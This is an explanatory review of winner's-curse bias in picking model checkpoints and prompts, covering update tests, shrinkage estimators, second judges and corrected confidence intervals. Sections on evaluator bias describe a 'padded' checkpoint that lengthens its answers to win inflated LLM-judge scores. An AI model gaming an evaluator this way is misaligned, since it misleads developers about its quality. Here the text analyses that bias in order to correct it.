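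They also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation for one model on the law questions. Nested cross-validation, which required 20 complete repeats of the search, gave an estimate of 32.4% for the whole procedure, and SIREN gave 32.7% for its own weighted rule. In a separate experiment with repeated searches, the weighted rule did 0.5 points worse than the usual practice of deploying the search's winner. The 95% interval ran from 3.0 points worse to 1.9 points better, which is too wide to show that the two approaches perform within a point of each other.

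A developer who plans to deploy the top prompt would want a much smaller τ. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 1 point multiplies a prompt's weight by 2.7. But as τ shrinks, the method gets closer to simply picking the top scorer, with the same trouble near ties.

### Testing an update on the old items

The items used to choose a model are unsuitable for reporting its quality, because the winner's score on them is inflated, but they can still be useful for testing its successor. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who picks the top-scoring model, the parent, then trains an updated version, the child, and wants to know whether the child is better. The parent's inflated score on the old items makes the child look worse by comparison, as in lock-in, but here that bias guards against accepting a bad update.

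Reusing the old items also requires fewer new answers. The developer has already recorded the parent's answers to them, so each comparison takes one new answer instead of two. With 256 old items and a budget of 256 new answers, the developer gets 256 comparisons on old items or 128 on new ones. With a budget of 334, they can combine all the old items with 39 new ones to get 295 comparisons, whereas new items alone would give 167.

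The test uses only items where exactly one of the two models is right. An item is a repair if only the child is right and a regression if only the parent is. If the child is no better than the parent, each of these items has at most an even chance of being a repair. The developer therefore calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these items, would land heads at least as many times as there were repairs, and accepts the child if that probability is at most 5%. For example, with 15 repairs and 5 regressions the probability is 2.1%, so the child passes. With 14 and 6 it is 5.8%, so the child fails.

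Selecting the parent can't make this test accept bad updates more often. If a regression were instead a repair, the parent would have got that item wrong instead of right, and so would have been less likely to win. For a given number of disagreements, selection therefore tends to reduce the number of repairs. Chen and Li prove that the chance of accepting a child that is no better than its parent is at most 5%, whichever parent won.

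The theorem has several conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one population, and any new items come from the same population.
- Each answer is simply right or wrong, by the same scoring rule for choosing and testing.
- The developer always picks the top scorer and breaks ties by a fixed rule.
- The developer fixes the child's training recipe, including its data and random seed, without using the selection scores.

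The models' errors on an item can be correlated in any way, which matters because checkpoints from one base model often fail together. The condition on the recipe is easier to violate. A developer violates it by looking at the questions the parent got wrong and collecting training data to fix them, because the child may then do unusually well on those items. The guarantee also covers only one update, so the risk of accepting a bad one adds up over a series.

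Chen and Li tested the method on Banking77, the bank-message task, and on word inflection, such as producing the past tense of a verb. In each trial, they chose one of three parents on 256 items and trained a child from it. They trained half the children with a sound recipe and half with one designed to cause forgetting or overfitting. The table compares their test with a carefully calibrated test on new items, using the same number of new answers. Accuracy is the average for the models kept under each test, whether parent or child.

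| Task and test | Comparisons | Sound recipes accepted | Harmful recipes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, old items | 256 | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 79.0% |
| Banking77, new items only | 128 | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 78.8% |
| Inflection, old and new items | 295 | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 62.0% |
| Inflection, new items only | 167 | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 62.3% |

Both tests did much better than always accepting the child, which gave 62.2% on Banking77 and 60.1% on inflection. Only one child with a harmful recipe passed, and it had actually improved by 1.9 points on separate test data.

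Chen and Li did not show that reusing items gave better accuracy than using new ones. The difference was +0.2 points on Banking77 (95% interval −0.9 to 1.4) and −0.2 points on inflection (−0.7 to 0.3). Reuse made the child's gain look 1.1 to 1.8 points too small on average, which offset some of the benefit of extra comparisons. Most sound recipes gained about 10 points or more, so even the smaller test usually detected them.

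Reuse should help more with smaller gains. In 112 earlier inflection trials, the test that reused old items accepted 99 useful updates, while the test that used new items accepted 86, and average accuracy was 1.0 points higher with reuse. But Chen and Li made this comparison after the fact, so it is weaker evidence. Both tests would usually miss a true gain of 2 points if parent and child disagree on 22% of items, because the gain measured on 256 items would then have a standard error of 2.9 points.

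The developer can also stop as soon as the remaining items can't change the verdict. On Banking77 this would have saved an average of 96 of the 256 answers with old items and 48 with new ones. However, the developer gets only the verdict. The parent's old score is still too high, and the developer would still need new items to publish an accurate score for either model.

### When a separate set makes the choice worse

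A held-out score comes too late to improve the choice. Keeping a separate set for making the final choice sounds more promising, but it takes data away from the rest of the search. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Lévesque, who tuned a type of classifier called a support vector machine on 118 datasets and compared three possible remedies:

- Reshuffling draws a new split into training and validation data for each setting.
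- A separate selection set serves only to choose the final setting.
- Posterior-mean selection fits a statistical model to all the scores and picks the setting the model rates highest, instead of the one with the highest single score.

Reshuffling improved the final classifiers, especially when each setting had only one validation set. Posterior-mean selection could improve them further. Using a separate selection set made them worse, probably because it left less data for training and validation and because a small selection set also gives noisy scores. AIRA2's three-way split also included a separate selection set, which made only a marginal difference.

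*Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found that reshuffling also often helps with random search. The benefit was again largest with a single validation set, where reshuffling often made the results competitive with those of cross-validation, with less computation. This need not conflict with Schneider and colleagues' finding that new splits slightly increased overtuning because, as they point out, one can't tell from overtuning which of two tuning methods produces the better model.

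These results don't apply directly to finished checkpoints. Reshuffling changes both the training and validation data, and a developer choosing among 20 existing checkpoints can't change their training data. Giving each checkpoint different test items would only add noise that shared items cancel. Posterior-mean selection is easier to adapt, since fitting a curve through the scores of neighbouring coefficient values is a similar method.

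### A second evaluator

Scoring on held-out items doesn't remove a judge's bias. The same judge would give the padded checkpoint its 10 extra points again, and the held-out score would seem to confirm that choosing it was right.

The table shows how much error can remain in the reported score after switching to a new set of items, in a milder hypothetical case. The judge's bias varies between the 20 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to quality. The second judge's bias varies by the same amount. Each value is the average number of percentage points by which the reported score exceeds the winner's true quality.

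| How the developer scores the winner | After choosing on 500 items | After choosing on 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, same judge | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| New items, same judge | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| New items, second judge, correlation of 0.5 between the biases | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New items, second judge, independent biases | 0 | 0 |

When the selection set has 500 items, most of the overstatement comes from noise, which scoring on new items removes. With 8,000 items, most of it comes from the evaluator's bias, so new items remove only about a fifth of the overstatement. A second evaluator is therefore more important when the selection set is larger.

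The second evaluator doesn't have to be unbiased for every checkpoint, but its errors have to be independent of the first one's. Using a language model from a different company as the second judge is not enough, because both models may give higher scores to long answers. The developer can check for shared errors by giving both judges a sample of answers whose quality is known and seeing whether they overrate the same ones.

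The problem also affects Chen and Li's test. They note that exactly matching the right answer and getting a judge's approval are different targets. If a judge evaluates the answers, the test could show only that the judge approves of the child more often.

Human raters are a natural second evaluator when the main judge is a language model, and a small sample is enough to detect a large bias. If people rate 200 of the padded checkpoint's answers, their score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the judge's 10-point error would stand out. Detecting a 1-point bias would take about 8,000 ratings. The developer also shouldn't use these ratings to choose a checkpoint. A developer who rejects one winner after another until the raters agree with the judge is selecting for errors in both the ratings and the judge's scores.

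## Shrinking scores before choosing or reporting

A developer with no items to spare can still correct a winning score, usually by shrinkage, which pulls each noisy score towards the group average in proportion to its unreliability.

### The shrunken estimate

Before scoring a checkpoint, the developer's best guess at its true quality is the group average, with a typical error of s. The score is a second guess, with a typical error of e. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each guess by one over its squared error. The score's share of the weight is then

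(1/e²)/(1/e² + 1/s²) = s²/(s² + e²)

which is the reliability. So

shrunken estimate = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

In the running example, the winner's measured lead of 4.2 points shrinks to 0.8. The typical error of this estimate is s × e/√(s² + e²), or 0.9 points, so a 95% interval for the true lead runs from −0.9 to 2.6 points.

This estimate is biased in the ordinary sense. If a checkpoint's true lead is 2 points, its score averages +2 over many tests, while its shrunken estimate averages only +0.4. But the developer knows only the score. Among all checkpoints that score +2, the true lead averages 0.4 points, so the shrunken estimate is right on average and the score is 1.6 points too high. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner’s Curse and the Need to Shrink*, describe the same pattern for researchers who look only at statistically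 significant results. As the threshold for significance rises, the raw results increasingly exaggerate effect sizes, while the average error of the shrunken estimates goes to zero.

A correct Bayesian estimate needs no further adjustment for selection. Once the developer has all 20 scores, being told which is highest adds no information, so it can't change what the developer should believe about that checkpoint. Andrews and colleagues make the same point mathematically, noting that the winner's identity is a function of the data, which the estimate is already conditioned on.

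Choosing the checkpoint with the highest shrunken estimate does not bring the optimizer's curse back if the shrinkage is right. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it would, because adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates to pick the highest from. But each shrunken estimate is correct on average given the scores, and the scores determine which checkpoint wins, so the winner's estimate is also correct on average.

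### Estimating the spread from the scores

The developer needs a value for s, the true spread. The variance of the scores is the true variance plus the noise variance, so

s² ≈ observed variance of the scores − noise variance

If the 20 scores have a variance of 5 and the noise variance is 4, the estimate of s² is 1. This approach is called empirical Bayes because the developer estimates the prior (the distribution of true quality before any scores are known) from the scores.

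When checkpoints are scored on the same test items, the developer should subtract only the variance of the noise that differs between them. If each score's error has a variance of 4 and the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the noise that differs has a variance of 1. If the observed scores have a variance of about 2, subtracting 1 gives an estimated true variance of about 1. Subtracting the full 4 would give −2, which is impossible for a variance.

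A closely related method is older. In the 1950s, Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates several quantities at once, taking each measurement at face value is not the most accurate approach overall. The James–Stein estimator replaces the reliability with

1 − (N − 3) × e²/S

where N is the number of candidates and S is the sum of their squared distances from the average. For 20 scores with a variance of 5, S is 95 and the factor is 0.28. Simple subtraction gives 0.20, which shrinks slightly too much on average because it divides by a noisy estimate of the variance.

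With four or more candidates and equal, independent normal noise, this estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true qualities are. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates this by using 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 at-bats to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. The shrunken predictions had 28% of the total squared error of the raw averages.

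Both methods shrink every score by the same proportion, which is right if true quality is normally distributed. Tweedie's formula drops that assumption:

expected quality = score + e² × (slope of the log density of scores at that point)

The density describes how common each score is. Above the peak, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. It does so because more candidates have a quality just below a high score than just above it, so a candidate with that score is more likely to be a worse one that got lucky than a better one that got unlucky. For normally distributed quality, the slope is −(score − average)/(s² + e²), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage.

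*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examined the formula as a correction for selection bias. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains, the formula is attractive because an analyst who can estimate the density of the scores doesn't need to know the prior. Geneticists can estimate this density because they measure very many gene variants at once. A developer with 20 checkpoints can't estimate the slope at the top score with any precision, so the normal formula is usually more practical.

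### When shrinkage changes the choice

With equal reliabilities and a common average, shrinkage corrects the reported score but leaves the choice alone.

Shrinking can change the order of candidates when some answer more items than others, as in the earlier comparison of a quick test with a long one. For example, a checkpoint that scores 4 points above the average on 500 items could fall behind one that scores 2 points above it on 8,000.

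| Items | Measured lead | Reliability | Shrunken lead | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 8,000 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The second checkpoint is the better choice, with about a 79% chance of being truly better. The first would have needed a measured lead of 8 points to be an equally good choice. The developer could also test the first checkpoint on another 7,500 items before deciding, but this would have about a 15% chance of reversing the decision and would raise the expected quality of the final choice by only about 0.06 points.

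Shrinking can also change the order of candidates when they come from groups with different averages. Suppose checkpoints from one recipe average 68% and those from another average 72%, and all the scores have a reliability of 0.2 within their group. A checkpoint from the first recipe that scores 75% shrinks to 69.4%, while one from the second that scores 74% shrinks to 72.4%. Shrinking both towards a single overall average would have left the checkpoint from the first recipe ahead. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* raises the question of which other cases to learn from, and shows how to shrink towards a fitted line instead of a single average. For checkpoints from one run, the line could be the trend in scores over training. Choosing by scores shrunk this way resembles the posterior-mean selection that Lévesque tested for hyperparameters.

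### Where the assumptions fail

Twenty candidates are too few to estimate the true spread well. In the running example, the observed variance of the scores would fall below the noise variance in nearly 30% of cases. The developer would then estimate s² as zero and conclude that the checkpoints were all equally good. In 95% of cases, the estimated reliability would be between 0 and 0.54, while the correct value is 0.2.

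Having to estimate s² raises the expected squared error in this example by 40% compared with knowing it, according to the formula in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. (This version of the formula treats the group's average as known.) The error is still 72% lower than with the raw scores. The developer should also report a wider interval. The same source gives an adjustment that widens the winner's interval from 1.8 points either side to about 2.9.

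The normal formula can be badly wrong when a few candidates are exceptional. Suppose one recipe in 20 produces a model 4.6 points better than the others, which are all equally good. The true spread is again 1 point, so the formula still uses a reliability of 0.2. For a model that scores 8 points above the ordinary ones, the formula gives an expected lead of 1.8 points, but the correct answer is 4.5, because that model is almost certainly one of the exceptional ones. For a model that scores 2 points above, the formula gives 0.6 instead of the correct 0.2. With heavy-tailed noise, by contrast, a very high score is more likely to be a fluke and should shrink further.

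The James–Stein theorem covers only the total error, so it allows large errors for unusual candidates, and a developer cares most about the top candidate. In the baseball data, Roberto Clemente's early average of .400 shrank to .294, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. One compromise is to limit how far any score can move. A limit of one standard error would have put Clemente at .334 while giving up only about 10% of the method's overall advantage. In the running example, though, the same limit would leave the winner at +2.2, which is still 1.3 points too high.

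Andrews and colleagues found larger failures in data on economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. They simulated selecting the best neighbourhoods in 50 regions, using estimates shrunk under a normal prior. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region. Coverage tended to be worse where the normal curve fitted worse.

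Shrinkage can't correct an error common to all the candidates, such as an easy set of shared items, because the group average contains the same error. Evaluator bias that differs between candidates is harder to correct, because it looks like a real difference. Suppose a judge's bias varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer uses 8,000 items. The scores then have a variance of 2.25, of which 0.25 is noise. The developer would estimate s² as 2 instead of 1 and the reliability as 0.89 instead of 0.44, and would shrink the winner's measured lead of 2.8 points to 2.5, when its true lead is 1.2. The padded checkpoint's score, 5 points above average on 8,000 items, would shrink to 4 points above average at a reliability of 0.8, although its true quality is 5 points below average. Reusing items in an adaptive search also breaks the assumptions behind shrinkage,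 as Hu and Tang's mixed results showed.

### The dispute over the prior

Smith and Winkler describe Bayesian adjustment as "disciplined skepticism". Critics doubt that it is disciplined, because the result depends on a prior that the analyst has to supply. One commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* accepted the argument but couldn't see which prior to use. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the estimates lose their guarantee if the assumed prior differs from the true distribution. It adds that people's priors are generally too wide, which leaves some of the bias in place. One remedy is a hierarchical prior, which treats the group's average as uncertain and updates it using the scores. But this adds another prior, and Hayashi (2025) notes that the choice of prior at both levels can significantly affect the results.

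Taking scores at face value assumes a prior, just as shrinking them does. As s grows, the reliability approaches 1 and the shrunken estimate approaches the raw score. Reporting the raw score therefore amounts to assuming, before the test, that a checkpoint is as likely to be 30 points better than average as 1 point better. That assumption is implausible for neighbouring checkpoints in a training run.

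Even a poor guess at s usually does better than this. The table shows what a developer would report for the running example's winner, whose true lead averages 0.8 points.

| Assumed s | Reported lead |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| No limit (raw score) | 4.2 |

A developer who guesses twice the true spread still removes more than 60% of the overstatement. Earlier runs can narrow the guess. If the developer scored 20 checkpoints from a similar run on 8,000 items each, the estimate of s would fall between 0.6 and 1.4 points in 95% of cases. The developer must still judge whether the earlier run is similar enough, so the objection remains, but trusting any benchmark score requires the same judgement.

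### Corrections that don't need a prior

In *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) estimate how far the top score would exceed a baseline by chance if no candidate were truly better. They estimate the spread of the scores from those above the median, then multiply it by the approximate expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. If the winner's lead over the baseline is smaller than this estimate, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent.

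They developed the method for searches that add one variable at a time to a statistical model and score each version by cross-validation. When a step's lead is below the threshold, they subtract 1.5 times the threshold from that lead. They chose 1.5 because cross-validation scores can be negatively correlated with true performance, but they took the strength of that correlation from a single published example. The calculation takes seconds or minutes, even when the search takes hours. On four real datasets, stopping the search at the highest corrected score gave models that predicted better than stopping at the highest raw score, although the method overcorrected on one dataset. In simulations, it corrected too little when there were as many variables as data points.

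The method is less suitable for choosing checkpoints. It treats the whole spread of scores as noise, so it can't distinguish a luckily high score from one that reflects a real difference. With 20 checkpoints and the average one as the baseline, the threshold is 1.96 times the spread. That is 4.4 points on 500 items, where the typical lead is 4.2, and 2.2 points on 8,000 items, where the typical lead is 2.1. The verdict would usually be "practically equivalent" in both cases, even though four fifths of the second lead is real. The developer can get a better estimate of the noise from the number of items. The factor of 1.5 isn't justified here either, because finished checkpoints aren't retrained with test items left out. McLatchie and Vehtari's check for heavy tails is still useful, but it requires at least ten candidates.

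Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's score in a way that holds whatever the true qualities are. Their conditional method uses the fact that the winner must have beaten the runner-up. In the running example, the runner-up typically scores about 3.1 points above average, so the winner's score is a draw from a normal distribution cut off below 3.1. The developer then finds the true lead at which such a draw would exceed the observed 4.2 half the time, which is 2.1 points. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing "half the time" with 2.5% and 97.5% gives the ends of a 95% interval.

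The projection method instead widens the usual interval until it would cover all 20 checkpoints at once, which takes 3.0 standard errors on either side rather than 1.96. The hybrid method applies the conditional calculation but keeps the answer inside a very wide projection interval. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method as the default. The table applies each method to this typical case, assuming independent errors, and gives all figures in points above average.

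| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.2 | 0.3 to 8.1 |
| Conditional | 2.1 | −10.5 to 7.8 |
| Projection | none | −1.9 to 10.2 |
| Hybrid | 2.1 | −3.1 to 7.9 |
| Shrinkage with s = 1 | 0.8 | −0.9 to 2.6 |

The conditional method works worst when the top two scores are close. If the runner-up were only 0.2 points behind, the conditional method would put the winner 9.5 points below average, while the hybrid method would put it 2.8 points below. Shrinkage gives a much narrower interval because it uses the knowledge that checkpoints rarely differ by much. A developer who has that knowledge should use shrinkage, but one comparing very different models might prefer the hybrid interval.

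These corrections make little difference when one candidate is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The best site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites showed no benefit. The conditional and hybrid methods changed the original estimate by at most $3, so picking a lucky winner can't explain the failure. Andrews and colleagues considered 13 sites too few for a good empirical Bayes estimate. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to several selected options, which would suit a developer reporting on a shortlist.

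### The one-standard-error rule

Another common method, the one-standard-error rule, changes the choice but leaves the scores as they are. It selects the simplest candidate that scores within one standard error of the best. For checkpoints from one run, "simplest" can mean earliest.

In the running example, about four of the 20 checkpoints typically fall within this range, including the winner. If quality is unrelated to training time, taking the earliest of them reduces the average true lead from 0.8 points to 0.7. The loss is larger if the model is still improving, because the earliest checkpoint is then likely to be one of the weaker ones. McLatchie and Vehtari tested a similar rule with a wider margin of two standard errors. It chose the smallest models, but they predicted less well than those chosen with McLatchie and Vehtari's own correction.

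Choosing an earlier checkpoint can be worth a small loss of quality when training rewards something the evaluator also overrates. If the model pads its answers more as training goes on, and two checkpoints have similar scores, padding probably inflates the earlier one's score less. Choosing the earlier checkpoint doesn't reduce the bias if it was there from the start or doesn't grow with training.

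The protection also weakens as the test grows. Suppose the padded checkpoint comes last in training. With 500 items, the one-standard-error rule selects it about 31% of the time, compared with 64% for choosing the top scorer. With 8,000 items, the standard error is only half a point, so other checkpoints almost never score close enough, and the rule selects the padded one more than 99% of the time. A developer worried about a biased reward should therefore set a fixed margin in points, based on how much measured quality they would give up for an earlier checkpoint.
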